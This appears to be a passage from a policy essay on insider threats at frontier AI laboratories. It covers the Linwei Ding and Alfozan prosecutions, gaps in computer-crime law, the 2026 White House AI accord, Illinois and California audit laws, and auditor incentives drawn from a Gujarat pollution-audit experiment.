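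Google did not notice Ding's uploads for about 18 months. According to the indictment of March 2024, the company detected him uploading more files on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told a company investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted what he took. Later that month he downloaded the earlier files to his own computer and resigned. On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared on stage before investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. This gave the company its first reason to search the history of his network activity, which it had held all along, and it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

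Prosecutors also alleged that Ding had an intern use his identification card to make it look as if Ding was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, ruling that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)).

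NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing his conviction.

The law allowed up to ten years for each theft, but the standard sentencing range was zero to six months. Chhabria exceeded that range because he thought it too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort". The range was probably low because federal guidelines raise it for theft mainly according to financial loss, and Ding's lawyers had argued that nobody had shown him selling or using the material commercially. This rule would suit stolen model weights poorly, because a thief caught early may have caused little loss that a court can measure.

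A thief weighing the risk would consider the sentences judges impose, not the statutory maximum. If he would pay $3 million to avoid a year in prison and has a 50% chance of getting caught, a one-year sentence deters him from thefts worth up to $1.5 million. A ten-year sentence would deter thefts worth up to $15 million, so neither would deter him if he had a $30 million offer for a model.

### The recorder at OpenAI

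Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that around 28 September 2026 he planted an encrypted recorder in a conference room he was not authorized to enter. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company used its own models to examine the device and work out who had planted it. National Herald reports that security cameras allegedly filmed him checking the hiding place on 5 October, and that staff found a second, similar device in his bag later that day.

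OpenAI referred the matter to the FBI. On 8 October prosecutors asked a court to keep the case secret because they thought Alfozan would flee if he heard about it. The FBI arrested him the next day and OpenAI dismissed him. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan's lawyers give a less sinister account. He had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, and the charge concerns recording conversations. One lawyer stressed that prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent (The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026)).

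By mid-November prosecutors had told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence of those offences or of espionage. But at a hearing on 24 November they said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer (The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). If prosecutors can prove what they are, the recordings look much more damaging than the trade-secret material, because an engineer's computer could contain company secrets for ordinary reasons. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

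| | Ding | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct began | May 2022 | About 28 September 2026 (alleged) |
| Company first noticed | 2 December 2023 | 30 September 2026 |
| One-way flight booked for | 7 January 2024 | 12 October 2026 |
| FBI's first known move | Searched his home on 6 January 2024 | Arrested him on 9 October 2026 |
| Main charge | Theft of trade secrets | Intercepting conversations |
| Position in early December 2026 | Just under a year in prison; appeal pending | Not guilty plea; trial pending |

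### What the companies and the state supplied

The first evidence in both cases came from the company's own records. Police were not monitoring Google's network or OpenAI's conference rooms, and most people would not want them to.

The success of a prosecution can also depend on private controls. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that large numbers of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected the argument, but it would be stronger in a case where a laboratory had let hundreds of people access its model weights.

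The state could search places that the companies could not. OpenAI could examine its own building and computers, but it could not enter Alfozan's home or seize his phone. Investigators did both, and prosecutors say the searches turned up photographs of another recorder and components like those in the hidden device (UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, relaying Fortune). In Ding's case, the FBI arrived with a warrant the day before he was due to fly to Beijing.

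Criminal prosecution also put the accusations before judges whom neither company employed. Chhabria overturned half of the jury's verdict, and Magistrate Judge Alex Tse later released Alfozan over the government's objections. An employer that can keep a dismissed engineer's shares has much less reason to examine its own accusation so rigorously.

### Detention before a flight

Incapacitation, or physical restraint, works regardless of what the person wants. Someone who expects a reward abroad may not care about a five-year sentence, but he can't leave the country while he is in jail.

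Under the Bail Reform Act of 1984, a federal judge can jail a defendant before trial if no lesser condition will reasonably ensure that he returns to court or that other people are safe. Tse jailed Alfozan on this basis on 19 October. The United States and Saudi Arabia have no extradition treaty, and prosecutors said a Saudi military official had paid for the tickets on which Alfozan's wife and baby left the day after his arrest. "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back, the case goes away," Tse said, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

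No private sanction could have done this. After OpenAI dismissed Alfozan, it could threaten him with little more than a lawsuit. If its guards had locked him in a room until his flight left, they might well have committed a crime.

The dispute over bail was partly about what economists call hostages, things a person loses if he breaks a promise. Alfozan offered $1 million of assets, and the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail and to refuse him travel documents. Tse reasoned that $1 million meant less if Alfozan could draw on far larger funds. A bond also deters flight only if the defendant bears the loss, which he would not if a government repaid him. The terms Tse accepted on 24 November partly solve this. Alfozan had to put up $500,000, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the other $500,000, so they would lose money if he fled, much as a diamond dealer's relatives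 suffer if he steals. He also has to wear a GPS monitor and obey a curfew.

On 25 November, prosecutors asked the court to put him back in custody, arguing that his ties to Saudi officials still gave him a reason to leave, and a hearing was due on 3 December (KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

He had by then spent about six and a half weeks in jail without a conviction. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that Tse said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" when he ordered the release. Jailing someone before conviction does real harm, and the judge was right to make the government justify it. That requirement also means the state can hold an insider only while it has a charge serious enough to support detention.

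Detaining a suspect does not help once a file has been taken. OpenAI found the recorder in about two days, which is quick for a hidden object, but a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in 28 hours at ten megabytes a second.

### Misuse by someone with valid access

Alfozan's charge fits because prosecutors say he recorded other people's conversations. Federal law generally lets someone who takes part in a conversation record it, unless he does it to commit a crime or civil wrong. An executive invited to the same meeting could therefore often have recorded it without breaking the federal statute, although California requires everyone's consent to record confidential conversations.

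Computer crime law has a similar gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. He had access to the database, but department policy allowed him to use it only for police work.

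The court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his access. A person does so only by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, whatever his motive. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who check personal email on a work computer against their employer's rules. That worry was reasonable, but this part of the law probably no longer covers an administrator who is entitled to open model weights but does so for a purpose the laboratory forbids.

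Other offences cover some of what she might do next.

| Conduct by an insider with a valid login | Charge that might fit | What may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights to sell them | Theft of trade secrets | Lax secrecy at the laboratory |
| Publishing weights out of conviction | Theft of trade secrets | No intent to benefit anyone economically |
| Corrupting a training run | Intentional damage to a computer | Difficulty proving that it was no accident |
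| Running an internal model for a forbidden private purpose | Possibly none | *Van Buren*, if she may use the model |
| Ordering the controls lifted | Possibly none | The order comes from someone entitled to give it |

Sabotage is the clearest case. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Thomas, a systems administrator who had deleted his employer's files before quitting. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court replied that nobody had authorised him to delete them in order to cause damage.

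The last two rows are the most worrying for AI. A chief executive who uses a model to attack a power grid commits a crime. But he may break no law during the weeks he spends quietly preparing the attack on his own company's computers, when he would be easiest to stop.

A laboratory can narrow the gap. If it gives an administrator a login that opens only the files she needs, she commits a crime by getting into the others. A written policy limiting the purposes for which she may use files may not create any criminal liability. The Supreme Court left open whether a policy alone can put a file off limits, so a technical block is safer. The reach of the criminal law therefore depends partly on how carefully a firm sets its permissions, and the chief executive may have set his own.

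### Suspects who leave first

A company can easily lose a suspect, as Twitter did in 2015. By the time it discovered that Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi employee, had improperly looked at users' data, he had obtained information from more than 6,000 accounts, including those of well-known critics of the Saudi royal family. Managers confronted him in December, and he quickly left the country with his family, according to RTV SLO's *ZDA nekdanja zaposlena pri Twitterju obtožujejo vohunjenja za Savdsko Arabijo*. Prosecutors announced charges in 2019, when they believed he was in Saudi Arabia (Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged With Helping Saudis Spy on Critics*). They were able to arrest his former colleague Ahmad Abouammo, who had stayed in the United States, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

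OpenAI did not dismiss Alfozan until the day of his arrest. Two cases prove little, but comparing them complicates one of the best arguments for private ordering, that a company can cancel a login within minutes. Canceling it limits the damage but also alerts the suspect, who may flee. When a company suspects an employee of a serious crime, it may do better to restrict the employee's access quietly and call the FBI.

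The state has weaker tools once the people who might benefit are abroad. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), including his own company (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). American sanctions usually freeze property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target. That can badly hurt a firm that needs American suppliers or banks, but it has little effect on one that sells only at home. These sanctions also came almost three years after Google found the uploads.

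### Insiders whom the state had cleared

Governments have vetted their insiders for decades, with powers that no laboratory has, and some insiders still betray them. Jack Teixeira was an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer networks and held a top-secret clearance. In 2022 he began sharing classified material with friends on Discord, an online chat service, apparently to impress them. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after documents he had posted spread online, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

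His superiors had caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in 2022 and told him to stop. The Air Force's inspector general later found that some of them had deliberately not reported all they knew, and the service disciplined 15 people. Race pressure cannot explain why they withheld information, because a military unit does not compete for staff with a rival air force, but reporting a colleague is unpleasant in any workplace.

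Teixeira's case also weakens the claim that heavier punishment is the state's main contribution, since he risked 15 years in prison to impress people in a chat room. The state is not always faster at catching insiders either. Google was slow to notice Ding, taking 18 months, but the CIA took about nine years to stop Aldrich Ames, an officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two lie-detector tests in that time.

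Vetting can keep out many dangerous applicants and still admit a few. Suppose four of 2,000 applicants for access to model weights would steal them. A good screening process that catches three of the four and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants would turn away about 100 honest people and admit one thief. It would also miss anyone who decided to steal only after starting work. A laboratory with state-vetted staff would therefore still need to require two people to open the weights together.

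### Officials, leaders and the December memo

Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and the government that employs them may want a laboratory's leaders as allies. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 election, then led a cost-cutting drive inside the government. A leader with such connections could reasonably hope for leniency, though this doesn't show that any prosecutor has treated Musk gently. Trump's pardon of Levandowski shows that even a convicted insider can receive leniency. Political control of prosecutions can also endanger honest leaders, because officials might threaten to prosecute a leader who had annoyed them.

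A chief executive who misuses the models has a simpler advantage too, because the people who would normally call the FBI work for him.

The Justice Department's memo of 3 December 2026 relies heavily on companies to police themselves. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department used the nine-page memo to explain how it will judge companies' use of AI under existing law, and disclaimed any role as a "general regulator" of the technology. The memo creates no new duties. Prosecutors may credit a company for a serious compliance programme even if the programme failed to prevent a crime, especially if the company detected the misconduct early and reported it. They will also consider whether the company's leaders understood the risks. Technical permissions and an instruction to obey the law are not enough by themselves.

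American law can hold a company criminally responsible for a crime that an employee commits on the job at least partly for the company's benefit, which gives companies a financial reason to enforce their own rules. Suppose that a conviction would cost a laboratory $500 million, and that a good compliance programme would cut the chance of a conviction after an employee's crime from 60% to 20%. The programme would then save the laboratory an average of $200 million per crime. If such a crime has a 2% chance of happening each year, the laboratory should be willing to spend up to $4 million a year on the programme for this reason alone.

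Credit for reporting a crime matters much less when the company is the victim, as Google was, because prosecutors have no reason to charge it. The credit could influence a competitor tempted to hire a thief for his files. A chief executive who is misusing a model might earn his company leniency by reporting the crime, but he would be reporting himself.

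## The White House accord and state audit laws: private auditors backed by government

Under the Justice Department's memo, prosecutors may give credit to companies that police themselves, but the department does not check in advance whether they do. Other arrangements made in 2026 would use private auditors to check. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, Illinois will require large developers to hire them every year from 2028, and California will approve auditors but not require anyone to use them. All of these arrangements let a laboratory choose and pay its own auditor. In a large experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far more truthfully once factories stopped choosing and paying them.

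### What six companies signed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and five chief executives: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

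The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

- **Internal controls** that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop the models from hacking into systems.
- **An internal team** that makes sure these controls work and fixes problems.
- **An external auditor** or evaluator that independently assesses the controls.
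- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The controls in the first layer mainly cover the behavior of models rather than staff. The accord does not mention vetting administrators or requiring two people to open the model weights. A log of everything a model does may also show which employee was instructing it, but an auditor could complete the work the accord describes without asking who can copy the weights.

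The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, no penalties and no agency assigned to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that laboratories can pick any auditor they like, with no government licence. It also raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks its public promise. The commission could easily check whether a company had hired an auditor, but would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust".

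The Cato Institute also worries that officials could punish a laboratory with little justification, because the accord does not define the government's powers. A laboratory leader who had annoyed the president might then face a greater risk of punishment than one who had misused a model with the president's approval.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that they had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

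Anthropic had already gone further in Amodei's September essay, promising to bring in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would match the promise. Such evaluators could question a suspicious exception while it was still in force. How far this restrains a leader depends on whether evaluators can see security logs as well as models, whom they may tell, and who can remove them. The December deadlines do not settle these questions, because a company can hire an external auditor without embedding evaluators.

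The board committee is the only part of the accord that operates above the chief executive. It would hear from the auditors directly, so he could not keep a bad report to himself. But OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman and could not keep him out, and boards have even less power over the signatories at Meta and SpaceXAI. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk controls SpaceXAI, so either could replace directors who opposed him.

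### Illinois: a compulsory audit of the laboratory's own promises

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

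The Illinois law requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance and the dangers of using frontier models inside the company. California's 2025 transparency law, which the Illinois act generally follows, requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties". The Illinois audit therefore very probably covers insider theft, and it may also cover secret use of a model by staff.

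The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. In practice, this will largely mean comparing the laboratory's conduct with its own framework. If the framework requires two people to open the weights together and an administrator has been opening them alone, the auditor should notice the failure. But a laboratory whose framework never included that requirement could pass despite the same conduct. SOC 2 examinations have much the same weakness.

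The developer pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must have no other financial interest in the developer. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor must get access to the material it reasonably needs. These rules stop a laboratory from paying a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year.

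Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. In late 2026, OpenAI earned $3 million about every half hour. The publicity may worry a laboratory more than the fine, especially if its customers or insurers read the report.

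The act may constrain a company's leader more effectively through reports from his staff. Large developers must maintain an anonymous channel for internal reports, update the employee who made a report each month and give officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Covered employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. If a chief executive ordered an engineer to lift a limit on copying, the engineer could therefore tell someone outside the company without waiting for the annual audit.

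### California: approved auditors and optional audits

California took a softer approach when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

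The first law, as given in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), allows an IVO to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, regardless of the result. The agency must prepare procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation for reasons that include misleading reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in the IVO's own cybersecurity, but these procedures do not penalize a laboratory that fails an audit.

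SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to undergo audits. The audits it defines can cover internal controls needed to comply with state law, so a laboratory could choose to have its protection of model weights assessed.

The bill's first AI version gave a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified its model. A later version created only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. In the law that passed, an audit is merely relevant evidence that a court can weigh alongside other evidence. This is fairer to victims, but it gives laboratories much less reason to volunteer for audits.

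### A chief executive's waiver

The table shows what each arrangement would do in the earlier example of a chief executive who signs an emergency waiver letting a loyal engineer work alone with the weights.

| Arrangement | When an auditor might see the waiver | What the auditor would compare it with | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | At no set time | The company's controls on its models | A report to the board committee |
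| Illinois SB 315 | At an annual audit, from 2028 | The company's published framework | Bad publicity and a fine for the company |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Only if the company volunteers | Controls that state law requires | Evidence for a court, if somebody sues |

If the framework allows emergency waivers, even the Illinois auditor may find nothing wrong. A failed audit has no personal consequences for the chief executive under any of these arrangements unless the board acts.

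American law treats company accounts more strictly. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave independent directors of listed companies, instead of the chief executive, the job of hiring and paying the auditor. It also barred executives from misleading auditors and made chief executives certify their companies' financial reports. Wilfully certifying a false report carries up to 20 years in prison. A similar law for AI could make the chief executive certify every exception to the rules on model weights. He might still lie, but lying would be a crime, and it would be easier to prove than his reasons for granting the exception.

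### Regulatory markets and private governance

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has developed the idea of regulatory markets, in which the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these regulators, which compete for their business.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, argue that officials lack the technical knowledge to keep up with AI and that companies lack the authority to decide which risks the public should bear. Private verifiers can design better tests than an agency and change them faster. But only the government can set rules for every developer, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or revoke verifiers' licences. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, so he has a stake in this approach.

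Their best evidence is that private rule-making has often lasted longest when a public body backed it. Private fire codes, for example, bind builders because states adopt them as law. They also cite FINRA, the brokers' regulator, which can inspect firms and bar people from the industry. None of the 2026 audit arrangements gives anyone the power to bar a laboratory's staff from the industry.

Dean Ball (2025), who was a fellow at Fathom at the time, proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies authorised by government would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. These bodies would oversee the whole firm instead of one model at a time, including models it uses only internally. His proposal therefore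 suits insider controls better than the accord, which focuses on how models behave. Ball adds that such a body could pass technical information between laboratories, with less antitrust risk than if they shared it directly.

The bargain is weakest against a leader who intends to misuse a model himself. He gains little from protection against lawsuits over what customers do, and he can avoid the inspections by not applying. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would remove that choice for the largest developers by requiring them to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

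Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, objects that private governance mostly acts too late. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, he argues that a private body cannot step in to stop a reckless developer, and that lawsuits afterwards won't deter people who think their next model will transform the world. He was criticising the 2025 version of SB 813, which included a strong legal shield, but his point about timing applies equally to the law that passed. The objection is weaker against a scheme in which auditors are present all year and can call on an agency with the power to stop training.

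### Why it matters who hires the auditor

Leicht cites the credit-rating agencies as a warning. They gave high ratings to very risky mortgage debt before the 2008 financial crisis. The companies selling the debt usually chose and paid the agencies that rated it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same objection to most proposals for IVOs, because a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient.

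A little arithmetic shows when the conflict matters. Let V be the value of a client's future fees, and c the chance that an honest, critical report loses the client. Let L be what the auditor would lose if somebody exposed a false report, and e the chance of exposure. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly when

c × V < e × L.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory pays its auditor $3 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the future fees are worth $30 million. If criticising the laboratory carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, an honest critical report costs the auditor an expected $15 million. An unlicensed auditor that would lose two such clients after a scandal has $60 million at risk, so it reports honestly only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25%. A licensed auditor with five such clients would lose them all if it lost its licence.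 It has $150 million at risk, so it reports honestly if it thinks the chance is above 10%. Licensing helps, but only if somebody is likely to discover the false report.

The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance, since an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. But small policies and exclusions for deliberate harm would still limit what insurers check. Another option is to keep the auditors but change who chooses, pays and checks them.

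### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many polluting factories to hire private auditors since 1996. The auditors measure air and water pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can close a factory or have its electricity cut off. Factories chose their own auditors and paid them directly.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the board for two years and randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

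For the chosen factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random selection of factories. In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings also earned more.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the factories reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot from their chimneys, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, so auditors were evidently writing down numbers that would pass.

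Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully only at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. So reporting improved because honesty no longer threatened the auditors' income, not because the researchers had found more honest people.

The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, averaged across several pollutants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a factory from the middle of the range to about 42nd cleanest out of 100. Most of this moderate improvement came from the worst polluters, whom the board was most likely to punish.

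The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. In the arithmetic above, the first two reduce c, because a factory can no longer drop an auditor for a critical report, and repeat measurements raise e. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015.

### What AI laboratories could copy

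Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Every frontier laboratory could pay $5 million a year into a pool, which is less than OpenAI's revenue in an hour. A public body or the laboratories' insurers could run it. None of the 2026 arrangements requires such a pool, but a laboratory could agree to pay into one.

Random assignment is harder for AI laboratories because few auditors are suitable. Any competent engineer can measure smoke from a chimney, but an auditor of a frontier laboratory needs to understand AI, computer security and corporate governance. If only three firms qualify, a laboratory still has a one in three chance of getting its favourite, and the firm it draws may lack the right experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia to combine their expertise. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor,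 and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. The waiting period would matter in AI because an auditor may hope for a job at the laboratory she is inspecting.

Repeat checks would work for some insider controls. A second team could examine the same access records as the first, or try to open the weights with only one person's login, and either test would give a fairly clear answer. But no repeat measurement can show whether an executive had a good reason for a waiver, and copying a file may leave no evidence to check. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Such a body could at least catch auditors who signed reports without doing the work.

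An inspector who learns how a laboratory guards its weights becomes an insider herself. Gujarat did not have this problem, because an inspector can do little harm by knowing how a factory's chimney works. If three audit firms of ten people each take turns, 30 outsiders will know the laboratory's defences instead of ten. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive material on site and showing it to only part of the team, or using AI to summarise what auditors may not see directly. A laboratory that controls the summaries could use them to hide things, so someone else would have to check the summarising software.

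The largest difference is the regulator's power to act on a truthful report. Gujarat's factories cleaned up because the pollution board could close them. Illinois officials will have far less to threaten a laboratory with, unless lawmakers also let them suspend its work or bar an executive who lied to the auditor.
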